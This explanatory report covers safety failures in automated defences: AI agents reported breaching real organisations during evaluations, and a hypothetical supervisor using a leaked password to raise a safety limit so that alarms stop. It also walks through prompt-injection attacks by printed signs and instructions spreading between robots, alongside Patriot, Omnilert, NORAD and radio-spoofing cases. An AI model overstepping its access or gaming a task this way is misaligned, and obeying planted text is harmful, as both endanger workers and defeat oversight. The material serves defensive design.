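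Nassi and colleagues estimate that the protections they list, as opposed to Google's, would reduce every risk to medium or below. The estimate is fragile because it assumes that, with these protections in place, an attacker would need expertise in AI, a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge and several months of preparation. Those requirements give an average likelihood of 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If the preparation took less than a month, the average would be 1.33, and the risk from the window would return to high.

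### Signs that a camera can read

Many newer models read images as well as text, so an attacker can put instructions on a sign. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on drones and cars in *CHAI*, a study led from the University of California, Santa Cruz. They assumed an attacker who can't touch or hack the vehicle but can put up a sign and knows the model's standing instructions. They used a second AI model to suggest short phrases, tried them on the target model and then adjusted the sign's colours.

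The drone tests used simulated scenes, and one driving test used photographs of real streets. For the last test, the researchers put printed signs in front of a small robot car, with a second robot blocking its path. The table gives the share of cases in which the model made the choice the attacker wanted. The first three rows use images that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Task and attacker's aim | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
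|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone lands on an unsafe roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone searching for a police car picks the wrong car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car makes an unsafe move in street photographs | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car drives on, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car drives on, sign beside the obstacle | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL, a smaller open model, often made the wrong choice even without a sign, so the sign accounts for only 18 percentage points of its 51% in the street photographs. GPT-4o was more accurate without a sign but easier to mislead with one, which the researchers attribute to its better reading. A more capable model may therefore be more vulnerable to this attack, at least until its developers train it to resist.

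In one test with the robot car, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned a possible collision but then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The choice of words mattered most, but adjusting the colours raised the attack's success rate for drone landing from 26% to 73% on the images used for the design. (The university's account gives 68% rather than the paper's 73%.) UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* says that nobody fully understands why colour has this effect. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so a bystander might not understand what a sign is for.

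Some of these signs carried false statements rather than commands. The researchers put the name of the police force on a civilian car to mislead the searching drone, and this might fool a person too. Such an attack overlaps with false sensor readings. It could mislead even a model that never followed commands on signs.

### From one robot to another

A site may use several AI agents that share information, so one document containing planted instructions could affect them all. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, August 2026) tested this in a simulated kitchen. One language model, GPT-4o-mini, controlled up to three robots whose task was to put food in the fridge. The planted text told the robots to break a mug and an egg or, in a harder version, to put a knife in the microwave and close the door. The study had 252 runs, usually five for each condition.

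With a single robot, a bare instruction caused 35% of the breakages the attacker wanted, while a notice claiming that the objects were contaminated caused 65%. Longer plans were harder to plant through the robot's surroundings. Text in the list of things the robot observed caused, on average, 63% of the attacker's steps in two-step plans but only 15% in four-step plans.

The researchers then gave the planted text to only one of two robots, called Alice and Bob. When the text appeared in Alice's observations, Bob carried out harmful actions in all five runs, although nothing in Bob's own observations mentioned them. Alice never carried out harmful actions when the text appeared in Bob's observations. The model handled both robots in one request and listed Alice first, so it had already read Alice's observations when it chose Bob's action.

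In 13 of the 30 runs with several robots, the team completed both its legitimate task and the attacker's. A supervisor who only checked whether the food was in the fridge would have noticed nothing wrong. Investigators could also blame the wrong robot, because the model tended to assign the breaking to Bob while Alice carried on working.

Giving each robot its own request to the model stopped most of the spread. In a new set of runs, Bob joined in during three of five runs with a shared request and none of five with separate requests. The second result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 45%, but a test with three robots also found no spread. Alice still followed the text in its own observations.

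The researchers then tried 12 new wordings against the separate requests. Eleven failed to make Bob do anything harmful. The twelfth presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food that Bob was moving, and reached Bob through the robots' shared memory. Bob broke the egg in one of five runs, after the food was already in the fridge. Text in the surroundings would probably succeed less often in a real kitchen, because the researchers added it directly to the observations instead of having it read through a camera.

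### Which defences lower the odds and which remove an action

Filters search incoming text for hidden instructions before the model reads it. They will catch crude attempts, but an attacker can rephrase, encode or translate an instruction, or put it in a picture. Industrial documents also contain many genuine instructions. A maintenance ticket may say "switch off the fan before changing the belt", so a filter that blocked every command would make the tickets useless.

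Developers can also train a model to rank instructions, so that the operator's orders outweigh anything that looks like an order in a document. This training probably explains part of the extra effort GPT-5 required. Similarly, Nagaraja and colleagues found that Bob ignored planted subtasks that contradicted its assigned task, and that the wording that succeeded seemed to serve the task. An attacker at the chemical store might therefore present reduced ventilation as a way to protect the staff.

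NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes filters, this kind of training and the marking of data as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. These defences lower the success rate of attacks but not to zero, and an attacker can keep trying. If one poisoned delivery note in 100 gets through, an attacker who sends 100 different notes has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Syed and colleagues warn against directly comparing published results for these defences, because the defences act at different points in the system.

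Asking a person to confirm each action also lowers the odds that the system carries out a hidden instruction, as long as the person reads the request. The "always accept" button in the pump scenario is a plausible example of how people come to approve requests without reading them. Confirmation works better for rare actions, such as unlocking a door, than for frequent ones, such as changing a fan target throughout the day.

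Other measures make certain actions impossible for the model, whatever it reads. The simplest is to remove its write access to the plant. The blogger recommends both deleting the write tools and configuring the supervisory system to reject the model's changes. An AI without write access can still give bad advice, but instructions hidden in a PDF can't make it start a pump.

If the AI has to act, designers can separate the part that reads untrusted text from the part that acts. The reading model has no tools. It fills in a form with fixed fields, such as a date, a number of drums and a solvent from a list. Ordinary software checks each entry before passing it to the acting part, which never sees the original document. The fields must be narrow, because a free-text field would let an instruction through, as the calendar agent's answer did in Gemini.

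Separating instructions from data doesn't ensure that the data is true. A forged note can still list four drums when forty are coming, which is another case of false data. Engineers can check a number against a scale or an order, but they have no comparable way to check the intent of a paragraph.

*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system for defending networks of connected devices. Language models propose which protective measures to switch on, and a conventional program makes the final selection from a catalogue of ten, rejecting combinations that conflict or use too much computing power. Misleading input can influence the proposal but can't add a measure from outside the catalogue. In workloads of 500 and 1,000 decisions with replayed attack traffic, the program never activated conflicting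 measures.

A catalogue of permitted actions limits an attacker to those actions, but any of them may be wrong at a given moment. If the catalogue includes "reduce ventilation", an attacker can still try to get the model to propose it at the wrong time, so fixed limits on the permitted commands have to cover that case. The catalogue also restricts an attacker only if nobody has altered it or the program that enforces it.

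| Measure | Effect on prompt injection | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering text | Fewer attempts succeed | New wordings, languages and images |
| Training the model to rank instructions | Fewer attempts succeed | Text that seems to serve the task |
| Human confirmation | Fewer attempts succeed | Habitual approval |
| Separate requests for each agent | Less spread between agents | The agent that reads the text, and shared memory |
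| Reader without tools, fixed fields | Text can no longer order an action | False entries |
| Fixed catalogue of actions | No actions outside the catalogue | A bad choice from the catalogue |
| No write access | No direct changes to the plant | Bad advice to people |

All of these measures have drawbacks. Burbano and colleagues point out that a vehicle sometimes needs to obey an unexpected sign, such as one held by a road worker, so designers can't simply stop it from reading signs. They also argue that accepting instructions only from verified people fails on public streets, where nobody can list those people in advance. Verification is much more practical at a fenced industrial site, which has a list of staff and contractors. If the remaining risk is still too high, the NCSC advises that the job may not suit a language model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over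 Prompt Injection Attacks*.

### What the store's AI reads

The operators of the chemical store can start by listing everything the AI supervisor's language model reads and who can add text to each item. At this invented site, more people can add text than the owner might expect.

| Material | Who can write in it | Safer way to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery notes | Suppliers, hauliers, anyone who can email the orders address | A reader without tools extracts date, solvent and number of drums |
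| Maintenance tickets | Staff, contractors, the firm that maintains the AI | Fixed fields for the AI; a person reads the description |
| Door log | Visitors who type their own names at the gate | Pass on times and badge numbers only |
| Fault messages and device names | Technicians, and anyone who takes over a device | Replace text with codes from a known list |
| Camera images | Anyone with a sign in view, including beyond the fence, and whoever labels drums or lorries | Pass on "person at the east fence" but not any words in the picture |
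| The AI's earlier notes | Indirectly, every author above | Delete them regularly, or store only checked values |

The table omits the gas readings because a number can't contain an instruction, although it can be false. The last row is easy to overlook. If the supervisor summarises a poisoned ticket on Monday and rereads its summary on Thursday, the instruction may remain in the summary after the ticket is gone, much as planted text persisted in the robots' shared memory.

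One model currently reads all this material and sets the fan's vapour target. If a note led it to raise the target to 35%, the target would still be below the safety instrumented system's limit, and the supervisor would go on logging deliveries correctly. Checking those logs would not reveal the change, so the operators should review changes to the target separately.

Delivery notes may be useful to the supervisor, which could increase ventilation before a large delivery. Separation can preserve this use. The reader extracts the expected time and number of drums, and a fixed rule lowers the vapour target for that period but never raises it. A forged note could then waste electricity by making the fan run needlessly, but it could not reduce ventilation.

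The store would lose some flexibility. If a haulier writes "two drums are leaking" in the remarks, the fixed fields have no place for the warning, so the supervisor won't act on it. Somebody in the office has to read the remarks before the lorry arrives.

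## Failures without an attacker

A fault can disable a defence or set off a false alarm, just as an attacker could. A rounding error can stop a missile battery from firing, and in 1980 a failed component caused a false warning of attack at NORAD, the joint air-defence command of the United States and Canada. Nobody had tampered with the equipment in any of the cases below. The Patriot air-defence system ran on conventional software, while the false gun alert at a Maryland school came from an AI.

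### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never engaged the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer calculated time.

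A Patriot's radar scans the sky for objects that resemble a Scud. When it detects one, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The system then processes radar signals only from the range gate, a limited area around that position. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud.

The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert this count using registers of only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact value in binary, much as one third has none in decimals, so the conversion lost a little precision. On GAO's figures, the loss was about 95 billionths of a second for every tenth of a second counted. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error was

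3,600,000 × 0.000000095 s ≈ 0.34 s

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

(The distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud.)

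The Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times that far. The Patriot's designers had expected it to face slower targets in Europe and to stay in one place for only a few hours. Switching the system off and on reset the clock, so with such short stays the error would have had little time to grow.

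On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users ran their batteries for shorter periods, so they didn't calculate that, in proportion, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours. They corrected the software, and on 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

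A restart took 60 to 90 seconds, so an instruction to restart every eight hours would probably have prevented the failure. The Israelis had found the error with external data recorders. American commanders also had recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

### Friendly aircraft in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries made the opposite error and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. On 22 March, the system classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. On 2 April, it classified a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala as a ballistic missile.

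The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several weaknesses combined in the Tornado's case. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that the Tornado matched them as it began descending towards its base.

The battery then sent the aircraft an electronic query called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado didn't reply, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit displays did not show. The battery could not use a second, unencrypted form of IFF because nobody had loaded the codes. Some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about the surrounding airspace.

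They had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little emphasis on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures, and that it blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder. The British inquiry lists the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The British account is more useful to designers, because a defence has to allow for transponder failures. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the encrypted form of identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises.

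There is less public detail about the F/A-18. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that a military investigation traced its loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators responsible.

The same Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The Defense Science Board notes that their largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack. But those nine engagements took place among some 41,000 friendly flights. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, there may have been millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could be expected to happen.

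The board recommended giving operators more control. But in the Tornado case a human crew launched the missile, which suggests that more control would help only if operators also had better information.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

Omnilert, an AI system that searches camera images for guns, raised an alert on the evening of 20 October 2025 at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The student in the picture, Taki Allen, was holding a bag of crisps. Armed police handcuffed and searched him, as Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*.

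The AI had no authority to call the police. Its alerts go to trained safety staff, who confirm or cancel them, and that evening the staff did their job. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Safety staff review and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports it to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
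| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The principal had not noticed the cancellation, according to an account of the findings of Maryland's inspector general for education in The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. The alert had gone to 15 people by text message, and the principal had opened the video and enlarged the image. Anyone doing this on a phone could easily miss the later message cancelling the alert. The inspector general recommended using Omnilert's app instead of text messages and reviewing how many people receive alerts.

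The officers who arrived were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The report no longer indicated that an AI had made the identification or that three people had rejected it. If a cancellation had replaced the alert on every phone, the principal would probably not have called anyone.

The company attributed the AI's error to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of the student's hand. The inspector general found no racial bias in the alert, but Allen's grandfather still believes bias played a part. Eberhart (2026) reports in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable* that four students sued Omnilert, the school system, the county and others on 17 November 2026.

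### Why most alarms are false when threats are rare

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if real threats are rare enough. Suppose the chemical store's camera software assesses 10 million movements a year, or about 19 a minute, and one of them is a thief. The software detects a thief 99% of the time and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless movements. In an average year it therefore raises 0.99 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

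0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

P(threat | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of events that are threats, d is the chance of detecting a threat, and f is the chance that a harmless event causes an alarm.

In *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) argues that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of systems that look for computer intruders. In the store example, catching every thief would raise the share of real alarms only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Ten times fewer false alarms would raise it to 9%, and a hundred times fewer would raise it to 50%. In Axelsson's medical example, a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, so a positive result is correct only about 1% of the time.

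In school security, too, few alerts involve a real threat. Baltimore County's staff have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to The Banner. The neighbouring Baltimore City district uses a different AI system, Evolv, to scan students as they enter 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 30% of the 14,000 entries each morning trigger an alert. Nearly all of these roughly 4,200 alerts are for items such as laptops and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next.

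The scanners may deter students from bringing weapons, as a school official suggested, but they could also have missed some. The US Federal Trade Commission has alleged that Evolv's scanners failed to detect weapons in schools on several occasions while flagging harmless items.

### When to act on an alarm

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the dilemma that responding to every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

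 The paper analyses policies for how long to wait before responding. A simpler rule compares the expected costs of acting and not acting.

Let q be the probability that the threat is real, given the alarm. M is the cost of missing a real threat, and F is the cost of acting when there is none. Doing nothing has an expected cost of qM, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − q)F. It is therefore better to act when

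qM > (1 − q)F

which is the same as

q > F / (F + M)

The threshold is lower when missing a threat would do more harm than acting on a false alarm, and it rises as the harm from false alarms grows. The table applies this rule to the store's 1% alarm, using invented figures for the harm.

| Response | Cost of false action | Cost of missing a thief | Act if q is above | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
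| Guard checks the camera | $50 | $50,000 | 0.1% | Act |
| Guard checks the camera, store nearly empty | $50 | $2,000 | 2.4% | Don't act |
| Call armed police | $20,000 | $50,000 | 29% | Don't act |
| Call armed police, theft could cause a major fire | $20,000 | $5,000,000 | 0.4% | Act |

In the last row, the rule leads to drastic action on weak evidence because its only alternative to calling the police is doing nothing. The guard could check the camera first. If the guard recognises every real thief and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, about half of the confirmed alarms will be real, which is enough to justify calling the police in either case.

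The rule assumes that acting on a real threat prevents all the harm. If acting prevents only part of the harm, M should include only that part. F should include the effect of false alarms on how people respond to later alarms.

Missing a missile could have killed the Patriot crew, and their mistaken launch killed two airmen. If those outcomes are equally bad, firing is justified only when the target is at least 50% likely to be a missile. Friendly flights outnumbered missile engagements by more than 4,000 to 1, so to reach 50%, the crew needed evidence over 4,000 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. The lack of an IFF reply could provide only a small part of that. For example, if one friendly aircraft in 20 failed to reply, the lack of a reply would be at most 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft.

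The evidence from the flight path would then have had to supply a further factor of more than 200, but the criteria were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land. The starting ratio is crude, because many flights never came near a battery. The ratio would be very different in a heavy missile attack, and firing on the same evidence could then be right.

### When the process changes but the model doesn't

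Both Patriot failures happened partly because the system was operating in conditions its software wasn't suited to. AI models have the same problem. CISA and its partners warn that a model can lose accuracy when its inputs differ from its training data, and that changes to a production process can affect the model's performance.

This loss of accuracy is harder to predict than the Patriot's clock error, which grew by the same amount every hour. A model may work well for months and then become unreliable on the day somebody changes the process. Restarting the model doesn't help, because its training stays the same.

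Suppose the chemical store switches to a solvent that evaporates twice as fast. The AI supervisor has learned how quickly the fan clears the old solvent's vapour, so it now increases ventilation too late. Engineers could notice this by comparing the model's predicted vapour level with the detectors' measurements.

The gas detectors may also be wrong, because a detector calibrated for one solvent can read too low for another. The SIS has its own detectors, but they would have the same calibration problem, so one purchasing decision could weaken both ordinary control and the emergency shutdown. Comparing the model's predictions with the detectors' readings might not reveal the problem. The store needs a rule that nobody brings in a new solvent until a technician has recalibrated the detectors and someone has retested the model.

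CISA and its partners note that errors in AI systems can also take longer to troubleshoot and recover from, because it can be difficult to understand how a model reached a decision.

### Objectives that leave something out

An AI can also work exactly as its designers specified and still be unsafe, if they left a safety need out of its objective. Suppose they train the store's supervisor to use as little electricity as possible while keeping the average vapour level over each day below 10% of the explosive limit. The supervisor could run the fan hard for 20 hours, holding the vapour at 4%, and then save electricity for four hours while the vapour stays at 39%. The daily average would be

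(20 × 4% + 4 × 39%) / 24 ≈ 9.8%

This meets the objective, and the SIS doesn't trip because its limit is 40%. But workers could spend half a shift in air with almost four times the intended amount of vapour.

The designers wanted the vapour to stay below 10% at all times, but the objective they wrote only limited its average. They could correct this by penalising every minute above 10%. Even then, the objective would cover only the air at the detectors, and the supervisor might learn to ventilate in a way that leaves vapour in a corner without a detector. A long trial with human review, like the one at Yokkaichi, might reveal such behaviour.

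### Agents that exceed their task

An AI agent may also take actions that nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. That summer, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

These incidents show that an agent's instructions and test environment may not contain it. The agents were taking part in hacking tests, so the incidents don't indicate how often an agent running a fan would exceed its task. An agent can also cause damage while doing what it was asked, as when code written by Claude destroyed a controller in Forescout's test.

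At the chemical store, someone might ask the supervisor to reduce nuisance alarms from the gas detectors. The supervisor should look for the cause, such as a drum that staff leave open. But if a maintenance ticket contains the password for the technician's laptop, and the supervisor can reach that laptop over the network, it could try to use the laptop to raise the SIS's 40% limit instead. The alarms would stop, and the task would appear complete. Removing the network path and keeping passwords out of tickets would block this route.

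## Jamming, interference and noise on communication links

The chemical store needs some communication links even without a network path from the AI supervisor to the technician's laptop. The gas detectors must send readings to the fan's PLC, the supervisor must send its target to the PLC, and the guard needs the camera picture. Any of these messages can be lost, arrive damaged or come from someone other than the expected sender. Depending on how the receiver handles these problems, a defence may stay idle when people need it or activate for no reason.

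Conventional systems were in control in all the cases below, and no account mentions attackers using AI. An AI supervisor depends on the same kinds of link, and probably on more of them than a simple controller does.

### How noise turns into lost messages

A receiver has to pick a signal out of background noise from motors, other transmitters and its own electronics. The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. *Optimal Transmission Power Scheduling for Networked Control System under DoS Attack* (2024) adds an attacker's interference to the noise:

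SINR = p / (j + σ²)

Here p is the power of the signal, j is the power of the interference and σ² is the power of the ordinary noise.

Digital messages consist of bits, and enough noise makes the receiver read a 0 as a 1. For a simple radio signal with two states, the chance of misreading a bit is

b = Q(√(2 × SINR))

where Q(x) is the chance that a normally distributed value lies more than x standard deviations above its average. One wrong bit is enough to spoil a whole message, as *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Energy Management over an SINR-Based Network* (2018) assumes. The chance of losing a message of n bits is therefore

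1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

The table applies these formulas to messages of 1,000 bits.

| Interference compared with ordinary noise | SINR | Wrong bits | Lost messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Half as strong | 6.1 | 1 in 4,000 | 22% |
| Equally strong | 4.6 | 1 in 800 | 72% |
| Three times as strong | 2.3 | 1 in 60 | Practically all |

Interference no stronger than the ordinary noise is enough to make a good link nearly useless. Staff who see 99% of messages arrive can't tell from that figure how close the link is to failing. Many real links can correct a few wrong bits, so they tolerate more interference, but they also fail abruptly beyond some point.

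Raising the transmission power or shortening the distance between transmitter and receiver reduces losses. In open air, halving that distance quadruples the power that arrives. The same is true for a jammer, so a weak one at the fence may drown out a strong transmitter on the far side of the site.

A constant jammer transmits all the time. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021) explains that this spoils messages and keeps other devices from sending any, because they wait for a free channel. A reactive jammer stays silent until it detects a message and then transmits over it, which takes less energy and is probably harder for staff to notice. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes a deceptive jammer, which sends ordinary-looking messages instead of noise and can reverse a sensor's verdict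 on whether there is a threat.

Deceptive jamming closely resembles spoofing, in which an attacker replaces a signal with a forged one. Replay, which Stuxnet used against sensor readings, substitutes a recording of genuine data. Spoofing and replay give the receiver false information, while noise and ordinary jamming only remove information.

### 2,020 missiles that didn't exist

The false alarm at NORAD on 3 June 1980 happened without an attacker or a noisy line. According to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a US Department of Defense memo to the president, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, showed a missile attack, and the number of missiles quickly rose to 200. In less than two minutes the command had ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Four minutes later the screen showed 2,020 missiles.

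After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's command centre also showed 200 missiles. The US Pacific Command launched its airborne command post. But NORAD reported that there was no attack, because the radars and satellites had detected nothing. The alert ended after 33 minutes.

The fault was in a small computer that prepared NORAD's warning data for transmission. With no missiles to report, it should have sent a string of zeros, but it began inserting 2s at random. NORAD's own screen received the data by another route and never showed a missile. The other command centres' displays also showed sensor indications, and the sensors had reported nothing, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start. Strategic Air Command still prepared the bombers, as it routinely did when data were ambiguous, to avoid losing them on the ground.

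GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes how NORAD tested its lines by continually sending missile warnings with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A single fault could therefore turn a routine test into a report of a mass attack. NORAD later switched to test messages in a different format. It also added software to compare each outgoing message with the data it came from, and a display of what the other command posts were receiving.

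After 3 June, technicians installed an automatic check to stop false data, but the fault recurred on 6 June and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Protecting the line alone would not have prevented the alarm, because the messages were already wrong when they entered it. A check has to cover the whole path from the sensor to the screen, so at the chemical store the detector itself should add the check to its reading, rather than a device along the way.

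### Dallas and the Polish railways

All 156 of the sirens that warn Dallas of tornadoes and other dangers went off at 11:42 p.m. on Friday 7 April 2017 and continued until 1:17 a.m., according to the City of Dallas' *Update on Dallas sirens* (2017). The city received more than 4,400 emergency calls between 11:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., about twice the usual number, as The Next Web's *Hackers cause panic in Dallas by triggering 156 emergency sirens* (2017) reports.

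The attacker apparently didn't need to break into a computer. Officials first spoke of hacking, but the Associated Press (2017) reported three days later that experts had traced the problem to the radio system, and that someone had activated the sirens by broadcasting a few tones. The city hasn't said how that person knew the tones. They may have come from a recording of the sirens' monthly test, which was due two days before the attack.

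To stop the sirens, engineers had to shut down their radio system and repeaters by hand, according to Reuters (2017). The false alarm therefore left the city without sirens for a real emergency until it could restart them, and thunderstorms were expected within days.

In Poland, attackers exploited radio-stop, a radio signal that triggers trains' emergency brakes. False signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains over a weekend in August 2023, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Railway staff reportedly also heard the Russian national anthem on their radios.

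Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, and prosecutors accused them of sending the signal three times on the Sunday morning. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that a leading cybersecurity website thought the incidents were most likely a prank. On the Tuesday, after the arrests, false signals stopped another 25 trains, delaying them by an average of seven minutes, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

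The railway operator said that passengers were never in danger, because radio-stop cannot affect the equipment that controls traffic. Poland's internal security agency sees the misuse as more serious. In April 2025, it announced the arrest of a man who, it says, had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year and had risked a large-scale disaster (ABW, 2025). The operator's view seems to fit the effects reported in 2023 better, since stopping is the safe state for a train. But a driver who has met many false stops may be slower to believe a real one, and emergency braking can injure standing passengers.

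Poland can't simply switch the old signal off, because trains sometimes need its warning to brake. Poland's Ministry of Infrastructure (2025) wrote that the signal could be switched off only once a digital radio system, GSM-R, was running, and that it couldn't give a date. The operator, PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe, says that GSM-R greatly reduces the risk of false alarm signals. The system started on the first sections in December 2025 and is planned to cover about 13,800 km of line. The operator's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) expected it to cover about 1,500 km, roughly a ninth of the planned length, after an expansion in early 2026, more than two years after the attacks.

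### Why a checksum doesn't stop a forger

Most digital links add a checksum to each message, a number that the sender calculates from the message and the receiver recalculates. Suppose a gas detector reports a vapour level of 14% by sending 145, where the 5 is the sum of the first two digits. If noise turns this into 445, the receiver adds 4 and 4, gets 8 instead of 5, and rejects the message. But anyone who knows the rule can send 044, and the receiver will accept it as a reading of 4%.

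On American freight trains, a device on the last wagon exchanges radio messages with the locomotive, and the driver can use it to apply the brakes at the rear. Schneier (2025), in *Hacking Trains*, notes that the devices date from the 1980s and use a checksum to detect errors or interference, but no encryption or authentication. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* warns that an attacker with a software-defined radio could send false brake commands, which might stop the train suddenly or make the brakes fail. CISA knew of no such attack, and the attacker would have to be within radio range. The rail industry is working on replacement equipment.

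The sender and receiver need a secret to detect forgery. In message authentication, they share a key, which the sender uses to calculate a tag from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the result with the tag it received. A forger without the key can only guess the tag, and a guess at a 64-bit tag has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being right.

A recorded message still carries its correct authentication tag, so a key alone doesn't stop replay. The sender also has to include a counter or the time in the data that the tag covers, and the receiver has to reject anything old. Encryption alone doesn't stop replay either. Dallas said it had added encryption to its sirens, but if the encrypted command is the same every time, a recording of it would still work.

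| Disturbance | What arrives | Checksum | Key and counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental noise | Damaged messages, or none | Rejects nearly all damaged messages | Reject damaged messages |
| Jamming | Damaged messages, or none, at times the attacker chooses | Rejects nearly all damaged messages | Reject damaged messages |
| Spoofing | A new false message | Accepts it | Reject it |
| Replay | An old genuine message | Accepts it | Reject it |

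None of these measures restores a message that noise or jamming has destroyed. Keys can also cause new failures, because a receiver with an expired or wrong key rejects genuine alarms. A rejected message is only an inconvenience for the store's door log, but rejection matters most for emergency signals that many people must be able to send. If a track worker's radio had the wrong key on the day a tree fell across the line, authentication would have replaced a nuisance with a missed activation.

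### Safety messages on a network that nobody trusts

A plant may send safety messages over the same network as its ordinary data. Proving that every switch and cable works correctly would be very expensive, so engineers use a safety communication layer designed for a network that can lose, delay, repeat, reorder or damage any message. They call such a network a "black channel" because the safety argument doesn't depend on what is inside it.

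The sending device adds a counter, an identifier for the connection and a checksum to each message. The receiver uses the counter to detect lost, repeated and reordered messages, the identifier to detect messages that went to the wrong device, and the checksum to detect damage. If no valid message arrives before its timer expires, the receiver brings the equipment to its safe state.

A longer checksum lets fewer damaged messages through. Suppose a link carries ten messages a second and noise damages 1% of them, or 8,640 a day. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a randomly scrambled message has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and one would get through about every eight days. With a 32-bit checksum, one would get through about every 1,400 years. Real checksums do better on messages with only a few wrong bits.

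The layers that check a message's counter, identifier and checksum are usually designed to deal with faults, not attackers, and many have no secret key. Where there is no key, an intruder inside the network could forge a message that passes these checks, so the plant has to add authentication or keep intruders off the network.

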